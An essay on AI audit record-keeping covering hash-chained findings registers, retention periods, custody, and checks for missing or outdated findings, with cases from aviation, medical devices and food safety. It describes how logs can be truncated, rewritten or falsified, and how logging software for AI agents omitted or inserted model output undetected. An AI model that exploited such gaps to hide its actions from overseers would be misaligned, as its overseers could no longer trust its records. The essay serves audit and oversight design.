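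| Event | What the entry adds | Larch 3 example (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | The finding and the location of its evidence | 16 March: lead tester opens the finding |
| Amendment | Old text, new text and the reason | 27 April: tester adds the retest result |
| Closure | Who accepted the repair, on what evidence, for which build | 1 May: senior evaluator closes it for Larch 3 with filter version 6 |
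| Sending | Which version went to whom | 1 June: evaluator sends version 3 to the auditor |
| Receipt | The recipient's own confirmation | 1 June: auditor confirms version 3 and agrees to follow it up |
| Access | Who read what, and why | 8 June: auditor's biologist opens the transcripts |

Sending and receipt need separate entries because the evaluator knows when it sent a finding but not whether it arrived. Access entries are easy to neglect, but they help narrow down the source if an attack method leaks, and they show whether the auditor who signed a favourable opinion opened the transcripts.

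Nobody should overwrite an entry, even to correct a typing error. If a tester enters 41 failures instead of 14, a new entry should give the right number, the reason for the change and the name of the person who made it. The old entry stays readable, so a later auditor can tell whether the change corrected a mistake or was an attempt to soften a finding. The PCAOB's documentation standard has a similar rule for company audits. Once an audit file is complete, auditors may add to it but not remove anything, and each addition must show its date, author and reason.

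### How a hash chain works

A rule against overwriting needs a way to detect violations. The usual method is a hash function, which turns any text or file into a short code. One widely used function, SHA-256, produces a code of 64 characters. The same file always produces the same code, but changing even a single comma produces a completely different one.

In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint also depends on the previous fingerprint:

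h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

Here e(i) is the text of entry number i, h(i) is its fingerprint and H is the hash function. The first entry has no predecessor, so the chain starts from an agreed value such as zero. Because each fingerprint is an input to the next, the last one depends on every entry.

SHA-256 is impractical to calculate by hand, but a toy function shows the principle. It adds up the numbers in the entry, adds seven times the previous fingerprint, and keeps the last three digits. For the second entry below, the numbers add up to 30 + 19 + 200 = 249, so the fingerprint is 249 + 7 × 14 = 347.

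| Entry | Sum of its numbers | Original fingerprint | Correct fingerprint after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 September: retest needed | 14 | 014 | 014 |
| 30 September: 19 failures in 200 | 249 | 347 | 337 |
| 12 October: filter 7 reported | 19 | 448 | 378 |
| 20 October: 3 failures in 200 | 223 | 359 | 869 |

Suppose someone changes the second entry from 19 failures to 9, which would bring the measured failure rate below the promised 5%. The numbers now add up to 239, so the fingerprint should be 337, but the register still shows 347. Anyone who recalculates the chain will notice the mismatch. If the editor also replaces 347 with 337, the third entry's fingerprint should be 378, but the register still shows 448. To hide the change, the editor has to replace every later fingerprint too, including the last, which changes from 359 to 869.

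With the toy function, it is easy to find a different entry that has the same fingerprint. An entry reading "29 September: 20 failures in 200" also adds up to 249, so the substitution would go unnoticed. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

### What a valid chain can hide

Whoever keeps the register can replace all the later fingerprints in seconds. The rewritten chain, which ends in 869, is valid and contains no sign that the auditor once recorded 19 failures.

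The keeper could also delete the last three entries, so that the register ends at "retest needed". *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI agents that design genomes, points out that any opening stretch of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. A reader therefore can't tell whether someone has removed entries from the end of the register.

Both tricks fail if another organisation holds the latest fingerprint and the number of entries. Suppose the keeper tells the developer on 20 October that the register has four entries and the latest fingerprint is 359. The developer can then detect a register with only one entry by its length, and a rewritten one by its fingerprint.

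A digital signature makes this outside copy hard to dispute. The signer uses a secret key to produce a code from a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the code and the message belong together. If the keeper signs the statement "four entries, latest fingerprint 359", it can't later claim that the developer invented the number. Signed entries also stop a hacker who lacks the key from rewriting the chain, but the keeper has the key and can still sign a false version.

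An outside copy protects only the entries that existed when the keeper sent it. A keeper that sends its latest fingerprint once a month could rewrite up to a month of entries undetected. The simplest approach would be to include the latest fingerprint and the number of entries in every handoff and confirmation of receipt. A dishonest keeper might still show the auditor one version and the developer another, so people who hold copies should occasionally compare them.

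*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) lists other places to store a fingerprint, including timestamping services, transparency logs and blockchains. It warns that if an organisation runs the log for its own records, others still have to trust that organisation. A findings register probably doesn't need a blockchain, since evaluators, auditors and developers have different interests and each can easily keep a copy of the fingerprint, which is a single line of text.

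Keeping records unaltered and available doesn't help if an entry was false when written or was never written. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested both cases using software that runs an AI coding agent and records what the agent does. They made the software leave out a reply from the AI model in 14 runs and add a sentence the model had never written in another 14. The software's own hash chain verified in all 28 runs, but a separate log, which the researchers kept outside the software, exposed every falsehood.

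The researchers ran these experiments themselves, on programming tasks of at most seven minutes, but the chain failed because of its design and would fail elsewhere too. Records can also be incomplete when nobody has tampered with them. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, a popular program called SWE-agent failed to record some of the model's requests to use tools, and the records still looked orderly. Evaluators' transcripts come from similar software, so even a perfectly sealed register may rest on incomplete evidence.

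Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that sealing a log can't show that it is complete. The proof concerns the actions of AI agents, but the argument also applies to findings. If an evaluator records three findings, the register, its signatures and any outside copies of its fingerprints will be the same whether the evaluator made only those three or made a fourth and left it out. An auditor who declares the register complete on this evidence alone will be wrong in the second case. The auditor can discover the missing finding only from a record that somebody else wrote.

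| What someone did | Does the chain alone reveal it? | With signed entries? | With the latest fingerprint and count held elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited one entry and left the fingerprints alone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cut off the last entries | No | No | Yes |
| Rewrote the chain without the secret key | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rewrote the chain with the secret key | No | No | Yes |
| Wrote a false entry | No | No | No |
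| Never made the entry | No | No | No |

### Three designs from 2026

Several researchers published designs for AI audit logs in 2026. Most are for logs that software writes automatically, sometimes at thousands of entries a second, whereas people write findings a few at a time. The designs are therefore often built for more speed than a findings register needs, but they address the same problem of trust.

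*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) presents a small program that chains the steps behind an AI-assisted conclusion, from source documents to human sign-off. Each entry links to the entries it relies on, so a reviewer can trace a conclusion back to the evidence. In a findings register, the closure of a finding could link to the retest, and the retest to its transcripts.

Nakrani tampered with freshly built logs 2,000 times, with 500 each of edits, changes of order, deletions and forged insertions. The program detected all of them. This shows that the code works as designed, but Nakrani acknowledges that the design more or less guarantees the result. The trials did not include cutting off the end of a log as a separate kind of tampering. They also did not include recalculating the whole chain, which Nakrani accepts is possible for someone who controls the storage.

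A chain takes little computing time to maintain and check. Recording an entry took about 22 millionths of a second, and checking a chain of 100,000 entries took 1.2 seconds. A national evaluator's findings register might not reach that length for decades.

A power cut can also erase the newest entry in a chain, because computers often report that they have saved something while it is still in temporary memory. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a prototype that gives the user a signed receipt for each record, stating whether the record has reached permanent storage. If the operator later loses the record or denies it exists, the user can present the receipt and demand to see the record.

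Waiting for permanent storage was about 113 times slower in Beshane's main test. The median time rose from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds, and the number of records per second fell from about 27,000 to 242. Beshane ran these tests on a single Apple computer, with the software applying one simple policy, so other machines will give different figures. Beshane also acknowledges that the prototype behind an earlier version of the paper did not reproduce the performance reported there.

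This 16-millisecond delay could be a serious problem for a busy AI service, but it is negligible for a findings register, so the register should never confirm an entry before saving it permanently. Likewise, an auditor should not accept responsibility for a finding until it has safely stored its own copy. Even then, Beshane's receipt covers only one machine. It doesn't prove that a second copy exists, and it can't by itself stop an operator from restoring an older version of the whole log.

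*AIREP* (Abak, 2026) describes an experimental format that splits the account of an AI system's action into four kinds of record: the decision, the instruction, the execution and the observed effect. An organisation's record that it sent an instruction doesn't count as evidence that anyone received it, and a record that someone carried out the instruction doesn't count as evidence that it worked. Each record must also state what it doesn't cover.

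When software compares the records, it marks each check as satisfied, failed, missing, not evaluated or indeterminate. Missing evidence never counts as a pass. A findings register could likewise mark a retest as missing until someone does it.

In Abak's own validation, all 54 test commands succeeded. An outside developer, Joel Hillier, then wrote a separate program to check AIREP records, and its results matched the expected answers in 17 of 18 cases. The project attributes the mismatch to an error in the expected answer. Hillier had the expected answers in advance, so the test was not blind. Nobody outside the project has yet shown that independently written programs can both produce and check records in the same version of the format.

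Another design, *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), protects events once they are in the log but expressly does not aim to guarantee that every event gets there. An auditor should look for this kind of exclusion before accepting a vendor's claim that its logs are "tamper-proof".

### How long to keep a finding

Retention rules differ in how long records must be kept and in when that period starts. In Illinois, the period for an audit report depends on when a model is withdrawn, while the EU's period starts when a product goes on sale.

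| Rule | What must survive | Minimum period | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Full audit report | Deployment plus 5 years | End of deployment, for the last 5 years |
| Illinois | Text the developer redacted from other published documents | 5 years | Not stated |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Technical documents and notified bodies' decisions | 10 years | When the system goes on the market or into service |
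| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Automatic logs under the developer's control | 6 months | Not stated |
| CMMC | Evidence that the assessor examined | 6 years | Date of the contractor's CMMC status |
| US company audits | Auditor's working file | 7 years | Release of the audit report |

The Illinois rule for audit reports appears to require the longest retention. The text that the Illinois General Assembly passed refers to "a frontier model" without saying which one. If it means any frontier model, a company that stays in business may never be allowed to delete a report. If it means the audited model, the final five years of the retention period begin when the company withdraws that model. Five years could still be too short for a model whose weights anyone can download, because people can keep using their copies after the developer withdraws it.

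The ten-year period comes from *Article 18* of the EU AI Act. Zhao cites a July 2026 amending regulation that applies the Act's high-risk duties, including this one, from 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The six-month minimum, in *Article 19*, covers logs of what a system did, not findings. But if a finding rests on those logs, its evidence may be deleted nine and a half years before the record of the certifier's decision is.

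General-purpose models have a separate code of practice, which developers can choose to sign. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories must keep reports of serious incidents for at least five years and detailed records of their safety work for at least ten.

CMMC, the Pentagon's cybersecurity scheme for contractors, shows how easily people can misread when a retention period starts. The rule, in the copy on CustomsMobile, counts six years from the contractor's "CMMC Status Date", but the DoD CIO's *CMMC Hashing Guide* (2025) counts from the date of the assessment. A contractor that follows the guide could delete its evidence too early if it received its status after the assessment. The guide states that it has no legal force.

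### A finding that outlives its file

Suppose Larch 3's developer releases Larch 4 on 1 March 2028. Illinois requires the developer to publish a report on the new model's risks. The report describes how a government evaluator defeated the biological-weapons safeguard. The developer lawfully redacts this passage for public safety, but it has to keep the original text for five years.

An auditor reads the unredacted passage at the developer's office later in 2028 but may not copy it. The audit report describes a material deviation and states that the developer has corrected it. It doesn't describe the attack, because the Act doesn't require that.

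On 1 March 2033, the developer deletes the passage because it assumes the five years ran from publication. In May 2034, Larch 4 is still on sale, and a tester defeats the safeguard again. The new auditor needs to know whether this is the old weakness or a new one. The audit report still exists because the model is still in use, but it doesn't contain the answer. The Act sets no retention period for the auditor's notes or for the developer's copy of the government's test report. Unless the evaluator kept its own file, nobody can tell whether the weakness is new, even though everyone has complied with the law.

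If every retention period had started on 1 March 2028, CMMC's six years would also have ended two months before the new failure. The seven years for company audits would have lasted until 2035, and the EU's ten years until 2038.

If a lost passage leaves the auditor unable to tell whether the developer fixed the weakness, Zhao recommends reporting the question as undecidable, naming the record that would have settled it, and listing the loss as a separate record-keeping failure. The auditor shouldn't treat the loss as proof either way.

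A better rule would start the retention period when the developer withdraws the last version the finding applies to, and would forbid anyone from deleting the evidence for an open finding. I would keep the short record of each finding permanently, since it takes up almost no space and a recurring weakness is hard to recognise without it. Keeping the evidence for ten years after withdrawal seems reasonable, though no study establishes the right number.

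There is a good argument for deleting some evidence sooner. Transcripts that contain working instructions for a weapon are dangerous for as long as they exist, and the longer they are kept, the more likely they are to be stolen. If a hash chain contains a transcript's fingerprint instead of the transcript itself, the keeper can delete the file without breaking the chain and add an entry stating who deleted it, when and why.

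However, a fingerprint can reveal an entry that has only a few possible values. If an entry can say only "low", "medium" or "high", anyone who sees its fingerprint can calculate the fingerprints of all three words and find the match. The keeper can prevent this by adding a long random number to the entry before calculating the fingerprint, and keeping the number secret.

### Who should hold the master copy

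The master copy is the version that prevails when two copies differ. Under the rules in Illinois and the EU, the developer is the main custodian. This keeps trade secrets and dangerous material in fewer places, but findings can embarrass the developer, and it may go out of business. Article 18 leaves each EU country to decide how a bankrupt developer's documents stay available.

CMMC lets a contractor under assessment keep its files while reducing the need to trust it. A private assessor examines the contractor's evidence. A program calculates a fingerprint for each file, lists the fingerprints, and then calculates a fingerprint for the list, which the assessor enters into a government database. According to eCFR, the US government's online collection of federal rules, the assessor must also keep its own assessment records for six years.

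Officials who keep only the digital fingerprints of a contractor's files can check years later whether the contractor has altered any of them. A government AI evaluator could likewise give a private auditor the fingerprint of evidence that has to stay secret, so that the auditor could later check whether the evidence had been altered.

A fingerprint can prove that a file has changed or gone missing, but it can't restore the file or show whether the evidence in it is any good. In the Pentagon guide's own example, a policy document, a network diagram and a security plan all have the same fingerprint, the SHA-256 code for an empty file, presumably because whoever prepared the example used blank documents. Harmless changes can also alter a fingerprint. The guide warns that some file-sharing systems change a document's hidden data when someone uploads it, so it recommends storing the evidence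 in a zip file.

An auditor is a poor choice to hold the master copy of findings, though it has less reason than the developer to lose them. Developers can replace their auditors, and in Illinois they can forbid an auditor to keep any copies.

A shared registry would survive changes of auditor and the failure of any one company. If it held complete findings, though, a single break-in could expose the known weaknesses of every leading model. A registry that held only identifiers, dates, statuses and fingerprints would be safer. Nobody has built one for AI findings, and governments and developers would have to agree on who runs and pays for it.

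The government evaluator is the best custodian of its own findings because it has the original evidence, can hold classified material, and doesn't sell the model. But it shouldn't hold the only complete copy, because governments change and the American testing centre has already stopped publishing its safety reports.

For most findings, the evaluator should keep the master copy and store a second complete, encrypted copy with an archive under a different authority. For classified findings, the second copy may have to stay within government, but it can go to a different agency. The developer should keep any evidence too sensitive to leave its premises, as CMMC contractors do. The auditor, the developer and eventually a registry should each hold the latest fingerprint and the number of entries. Once a year, someone should open a few old files from each copy to check that they are readable,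 because a fingerprint is no help if nobody has the software or the key to open the file.

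## Checking a compliance history for gaps

A register that nobody has tampered with can still be incomplete. A finding may be missing because nobody wrote it down, because the organisation that had it didn't pass it on, or because the auditor's work didn't cover the subject. A finding may also be on file but out of date. Other industries have well-documented cases of each kind of gap, and no single check catches them all.

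### Never written: the Boeing door plug

On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an opening where some airlines have an extra exit, tore out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries, and the crew landed safely. According to the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), the four bolts that should have held the plug down were already missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft.

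Boeing workers had opened the plug in September 2023 so that mechanics from a supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, could replace five damaged rivets beside it. Boeing's rules required a removal record, which lists the steps and inspections needed to restore a disturbed part. Boeing searched its manufacturing system and its other records and found none. Nobody who gave evidence to the investigators knew who had opened the plug or finally closed it. The removal record did not exist, unlike the permit that the night shift lacked on Piper Alpha.

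A separate message tracker, which staff used to chase the rivet repair, contained clues. On 17 September, staff warned in it that any removal had to be written up first, and the next morning they reported that a mechanic was opening the "door". But the tracker didn't count as a production record. On 20 September, an inspector gave final approval to the job that had exposed the bad rivets. She confirmed that every step of the rivet repair had a signature, but didn't look at the aircraft, where workers had already installed wall panels over the plug.

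The inspector could check every form in front of her and still not notice that one was missing. To notice, she would have had to start from the repair and work out what other steps it involved. The mechanics had to open the plug to reach the rivets, and opening the plug required a removal record. She later gave a similar description of the correct process.

The NTSB reconstructed the timeline from text messages, photographs, timecards and entry logs. A photograph sent at about 18:39 on 19 September shows the plug closed, with no bolts in the three visible positions. Boeing kept security video for only 30 days, so the footage was gone by the time of the accident.

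After the accident, a search of Boeing's system found 62 documented occasions since 2018 when workers had opened or removed a plug, each with a removal record. The search would have missed any openings that nobody wrote down, so it would be a mistake to conclude from it that the missing record was a rare lapse. An evaluator makes the same mistake when it reports that all of its findings have complete entries, because it can check only the findings that someone recorded.

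The removal record should have passed between workers within one private company, overseen by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), so the case doesn't involve a handoff from a public body. But a similar omission could easily happen in AI testing. A tester checking one safeguard might notice that another has failed, mention it in the team's chat and never open a finding. Testing software usually keeps a transcript, so an auditor has a better chance of discovering the omission than Boeing's inspector did after the wall panels were installed.

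### Not passed on: PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with a silicone gel it had no approval to use. French inspectors discovered this in March 2010, and the health ministry later advised 30,000 women to have their implants removed.

Ten years earlier, in May 2000, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had inspected the factory. It then sent PIP a warning letter citing at least 11 departures from good manufacturing practice, according to TradeArabia's *FDA warned PIP on breast implants in 2000* (2011). *Situation Update on Checking Procedures* (2012), by the French regulator Afssaps, states that the French health authorities didn't know about the letter at the time. An FDA spokeswoman said the letter had been public since 2000 but couldn't confirm whether anyone had shared it with France, according to Medical Xpress'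 *US warned French implant maker as far back as 2000* (2011). Publishing a finding therefore doesn't ensure that the people who need it will see it.

PIP's certifier was TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body that had approved the company's quality system in 1997. It audited PIP in November 2000, five months after the warning letter. In a case before France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation (2023), TÜV Rheinland argued that nobody had told it about an American refusal in May 2000 to authorise PIP implants. That argument did not address the warning letter, and nobody appears to have established whether TÜV Rheinland's auditors had read it.

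Information didn't flow reliably from auditor to regulator either. TÜV Rheinland gave its audit reports to PIP, and EU law didn't require the auditor to send them to regulators automatically. Afssaps notes that the French authorities didn't have the certification documents at the time.

The letter could not have exposed the fraud, because it concerned PIP's saline implants and a criminal investigation found that the company began using the unapproved gel in October 2002. But the letter might have affected how closely the certifier had to look. The Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) cites an EU ruling that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits or examine a manufacturer's business records, but must take all necessary steps if there are signs that a device may not comply. Under this rule, a certifier that doesn't receive a finding may lack a legal reason to investigate. Lawyers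 could still dispute whether a warning about saline implants was a sign that the silicone ones might not comply.

TÜV Rheinland's auditors had access to stronger evidence at the factory. In 2004, PIP made about 20,000 silicone implants but bought none of the approved gel. The auditors acknowledged that they had checked the purchasing accounts. The Cour de cassation held that the mismatch was an obvious anomaly and justified a surprise visit. TÜV Rheinland had argued that comparing purchases with production would have been complicated, because PIP bought many materials and might have been using up old stock. In a second case, the Cour de cassation (2023) found that auditors had played down faults they recorded and recommended keeping the certification.

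An AI auditor might face a similar situation if a foreign government's evaluator published a critical report on the developer being audited. The comparison with PIP is limited because PIP deliberately deceived its inspectors, which no handoff procedure can prevent. But the auditor can at least search for public findings from every country that tests models, and compare records that the developer's departments keep separately.

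### Outside the auditor's scope: Peanut Corporation of America

By February 2009, US investigators had found salmonella in the Peanut Corporation of America's products, an FDA official told Congress (Sundlof, 2009). The company's private auditor, AIB, had recently rated it "superior".

Accounts differ on which plant earned the rating. Food Engineering's *There's plenty of blame to go around* discusses the rating alongside AIB's March 2008 report on the plant in Blakely, Georgia, to which investigators first traced the outbreak. An Associated Press story in Medical Xpress (2009) links the certificate to a plant in Plainview, Texas, where salmonella also turned up.

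AIB did a standard audit of manufacturing practices for about $1,000. It also sold a more thorough audit for $20,000 to $30,000. The Blakely report didn't specifically mention microbial contamination. A private laboratory hired by the company had found salmonella 12 times. According to Marler's *Preview of FDA Form 483 Inspectional Observations of Peanut Corporation of America*, the company retested these products and shipped them after reportedly getting negative results. A customer who took "superior" to mean free of salmonella was relying on something the audit hadn't established.

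Government inspectors hadn't found these test results either. The FDA itself didn't visit Blakely between 2001 and the outbreak, as Schmit (2009) reported, and it paid state agencies to do about half of its food inspections. A state inspector visited on 10 June 2008, and the inspection form in the FDA (2008) file lists no samples collected. AIB can't have used this record in its March audit, because the inspection was more than two months later. It isn't publicly known whether AIB saw earlier state reports or read this one afterwards.

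Even if the state had passed every finding to AIB, it would probably not have helped, because the laboratory had recorded the salmonella but reported it only to the company. An auditor who receives every government finding can still miss a danger that the government didn't test for.

Besides the audit's narrow scope, the auditor's dependence on the company for payment may explain the high rating. Bart Stupak, the congressman who led the hearings, blamed this dependence and pointed out that auditors the company didn't pay had reached completely different conclusions. AIB's president replied in Food Engineering's *AIB claims mass media left out important information* (2009) that another auditor had also given the company a glowing report in 2008. That could mean the company hid its problems well, or that both audits had the same weaknesses.

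AI audits can have equally narrow scopes, so a reader should check what an audit covered before looking at its result. The audit that Illinois requires, for example, doesn't have to check whether a developer reported every incident. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) observes that most outside evaluations haven't included access to developers' live internal systems, so a good result for a public product may reveal little about how the company uses models internally. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that every evaluation produce a public statement of what it covered, its overall result and its limitations.

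### Not updated: the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had flight-control software called MCAS, which could automatically push the aircraft's nose down. Two flights crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after the pilots tried and failed to counteract it. Boeing was supposed to pass the relevant information to its regulator, whose offices were then supposed to pass it to each other. In an AI handoff, the information goes from a public body to a private one instead.

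Early in development, Boeing told the FAA that MCAS would rarely activate, so the agency didn't review it in detail. During flight tests in 2016, Boeing gave the software more power to push the nose down. It didn't send the FAA documents detailing the change, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020), which summarises an investigation by the Transportation Department's inspector general.

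The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training told the inspector general that they didn't, Courthouse News reported. The FAA then approved removing references to MCAS from pilots' manuals. The official who approved this hadn't heard about the changes, according to Insurance Journal (2020). Several certification engineers said they didn't fully understand the software until January 2019, after the first crash, according to The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS*.

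In 2017, a flight-test engineer could have truthfully said that the FAA knew about the stronger version, but that would have been useless to anyone relying on the old safety assessment. An evaluator that changes a finding should therefore send the new version to every person or team that received the old one and get a separate confirmation from each.

The FAA also relied on Boeing to decide which changes were important enough to report. A later inspector general's report, covered in The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight*, found that the agency hadn't focused on MCAS because Boeing hadn't identified it as significant. El Faro's operator likewise made repairs without telling the ship's inspectors. AI developers can change a model or its filters far more often than Boeing can change an aircraft, so outdated findings are probably a bigger risk in AI. Developers should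 report every change that affects a finding's validity conditions, whether or not they consider it significant.

### Comparing lists and tracing samples

An auditor can usefully compare separate lists of findings from the evaluator, the developer and any previous auditor at every audit, not only when the auditor changes. The auditor should match findings by identifier rather than by comparing totals, because two lists of 40 findings may each contain one that the other lacks. If the evaluator numbers its findings in sequence, it should be able to explain every skipped number.

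When lists disagree, the shorter one may be incomplete. By the end of 2009, health professionals had reported 78 ruptures of PIP's silicone implants, and the manufacturer's own reports brought the total to 448. Afssaps used the professionals' reports to look for trends and attributed the difference to PIP reporting more than its competitors did. After the scandal broke, professionals reported another 85 ruptures that had occurred by the end of 2009, so their original list had contained fewer than half of those they eventually reported for that period.

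The auditor should also trace a sample of findings in both directions. To trace backwards, the auditor starts from an entry in the register, such as a closed finding, and looks for the retest and transcripts that justify it. This catches findings closed without evidence, but it can't uncover findings missing from the register. To find those, the auditor has to trace forwards from a failure in the testers' transcripts and check whether somebody recorded it, sent it to the auditor and followed it up.

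If a fraction *q* of the failures never became findings, a random sample of *n* failures has a probability of about (1 − *q*)ⁿ of including none of them. If 5% are missing, a sample of 30 has a 21% chance of finding no omission, and a sample of 59 has a chance of just under 5%. To be equally confident of detecting a 1% omission rate, the auditor would need a sample of 299. Software could help search for possible failures, but someone must choose the sample from the transcripts, not from the register.

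### When there is nothing to report

If an evaluator sends nothing, an auditor can't tell whether it found no problems, ran no tests or forgot to write. It should therefore send a signed statement even when it has no findings to report. For the fictional model Larch, such a statement might read:

> From 1 May to 30 June 2026, our biology and cyber teams did not test any Larch model. They opened no findings that we can disclose.

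The first sentence stops the auditor from treating a lack of testing as a good result. The statement also lists the teams its author consulted, which reduces the risk of the 737 MAX problem, in which one office knew something that another didn't. A signature doesn't guarantee that the statement is true, but it gives the signer a reason to check it first and identifies who has to explain a mistake.

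### Matching versions to findings

A list of findings is more informative beside a list of releases. The table shows both for Larch's biological-weapons safeguard in 2026. It continues the earlier example, with the added assumption that the developer began letting users upload images on 9 November.

| Version | In use from | First test of this version | Days in use before a test |
|---|---|---|---|
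| Larch 3, filter 6 | 15 April | 27 April: passed | 12 |
| Larch 3.1, filter 6 | 14 September | 30 September: failed | 16 |
| Larch 3.1, filter 7 | 12 October | 20 October: passed | 8 |
| Larch 3.1, filter 7, image uploads | 9 November | None by 30 November | 21 so far |

The table shows that nobody had tested the version on sale at the end of November. A reader who saw only the register might miss this and think the safeguard had been sound since October, because the finding was closed. The original finding listed uploaded images as untested, so the auditor should mark it "retest needed". The developer may leave out changes it considers minor, so the auditor should compare the developer's list of releases with public release notes and, where possible, internal deployment logs.

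### Asking the evaluator

The auditor should ask the evaluator for a full list without first showing its own, because a busy official may approve whatever list they receive. It should also send the request to every team that tests the developer's models.

Outside findings are easy to overlook in developers' publications. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, which are developers' reports on their own models. Developers had done 68% of the evaluations internally. A history based on these documents would therefore consist mostly of companies' tests of their own products.

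The table compares what each check can detect.

| Check | Never written | Not passed on | Outside the audit's scope | Not updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare numbered lists | No | Yes | No | Yes, if they show versions and statuses |
| Trace from transcripts to register | Yes, if the transcripts survive | Yes | No | Sometimes |
| Require a statement when there is nothing to report | Sometimes, by prompting a search | Yes, if it is accurate | Only if it describes the tests | No |
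| Match versions to findings | No | No | Shows untested features | Yes |
| Ask the evaluator directly | Only if testers remember | Yes | Yes, if the evaluator tested more than the auditor did | Yes |

Gaps in scope are the hardest to find with these checks because every record may be accurate. To find them, the reader has to compare the audit's stated coverage with the developer's products and commitments.

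### Reconciling 40 findings with 34

Suppose that in December 2026, the evaluator lists 40 findings about Larch's developer, and the auditor has copies of 34. The evaluator says it is withholding five of the other six, which leaves one unaccounted for.

| Group | Findings | What the auditor should do |
|---|---|---|
| Copy on file | 34 | Compare each copy's version and status with the evaluator's |
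| Withheld as classified | 2 | Ask for clearance, or exclude the affected safeguards from its opinion |
| Withheld to protect the developer's secrets | 2 | Ask the developer for consent |
| Withheld until the developer repairs the flaw | 1 | Ask again on the date the evaluator has set |
| Unexplained | 1 | Find out what happened before signing |
| **Total** | **40** | |

The auditor first compares its 34 copies with the evaluator's entries. All the identifiers match, but two copies are out of date. The evaluator has since raised the severity of one of these findings from medium to high. The auditor therefore has current copies of only 32 findings, which it couldn't have learned from the totals.

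It then looks into the unexplained finding, GE-2026-038. The evaluator's audit trail has an entry for sending the finding on 11 August but none for its receipt. The evaluator discovers that it sent the finding to the address of an employee who had left the audit firm. It resends the finding, and the auditor confirms receipt. Both organisations record the cause, and the evaluator checks whether it sent anything else to the same address.

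The auditor now has 35 of the 40 findings on the list, and the evaluator is withholding the other five. The auditor can state that it has accounted for every finding, but it hasn't examined 12.5% of them. A developer might prefer to tell customers that its auditor had "accounted for 100% of government findings". The audit report should give both figures and state which safeguards the withheld findings affect, as far as secrecy allows.

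If the auditor had been unable to trace GE-2026-038, it should have reported the finding as unexplained. Counting it as "withheld" would have made the numbers balance, but nobody had decided to withhold it. If a missing finding could change the auditor's conclusion about a serious risk, the auditor should delay that part of its opinion.

The figures would still add up to 40 if testers had seen a 41st failure and never recorded it. The auditor therefore also needs to trace a sample of failures from the transcripts to the records, working at the evaluator's office if the transcripts are too dangerous to copy.

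### What outsiders can see of companies' responses

Because the public can't compare the evaluator's list with the auditor's, it can only look for published findings and published evidence that the developer responded. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, by Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh and two colleagues (November 2026), did this on a large scale.

The researchers collected reports on frontier AI models by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, published between March 2023 and August 2026. They then narrowed the findings down in stages:

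| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | 449 |
| Distinct findings in those reports | 1,120 |
| Adverse test findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard | 211 |
| Those that met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings without a specific, proportionate and publicly documented response | 154 (86%) |

The researchers used developers' own safety frameworks to judge what might be a credible hazard. They counted a developer as having responded to a finding only if it publicly documented a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. Only 25 of the 179 findings had such a response. The researchers also looked for effects on public policy and documented some for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one involved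 binding action.

The 86% figure may include serious findings that companies acted on. A developer might have repaired a fault without announcing it, or announced the repair without crediting the evaluator, and the study would count either case as having no documented response. Outsiders know about OpenAI's quick repair of ChatGPT Agent because the company wrote about it. If it hadn't, they could not have known whether the fault had been repaired.

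The study also can't show that the 25 documented responses worked, because a company may truthfully announce a new filter that fails its next test. It starts from published reports, so it can't measure responses to classified findings or to those that evaluators share only with developers. Companies may respond more readily to private findings because they can fix the problem without embarrassment, or less readily because nobody outside is watching, and public evidence can't show which is true.

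For 154 findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk, an outsider can't confirm from public documents that the company took suitable action in response. The Belfer Center researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that formal procedures for responding to findings and checking fixes could make companies' responses more consistent.

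*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* describes one such procedure, in which the company would send its corrections and its reasons to both the private verifier and the body that oversees it. The verifier would then retest the system and check that the repair hadn't caused related problems elsewhere. Developers could make a simpler improvement immediately by putting the evaluator's finding number beside each repair in their release notes, so that readers could match repairs to findings. If the details were dangerous, the developer could publish only the number and date.
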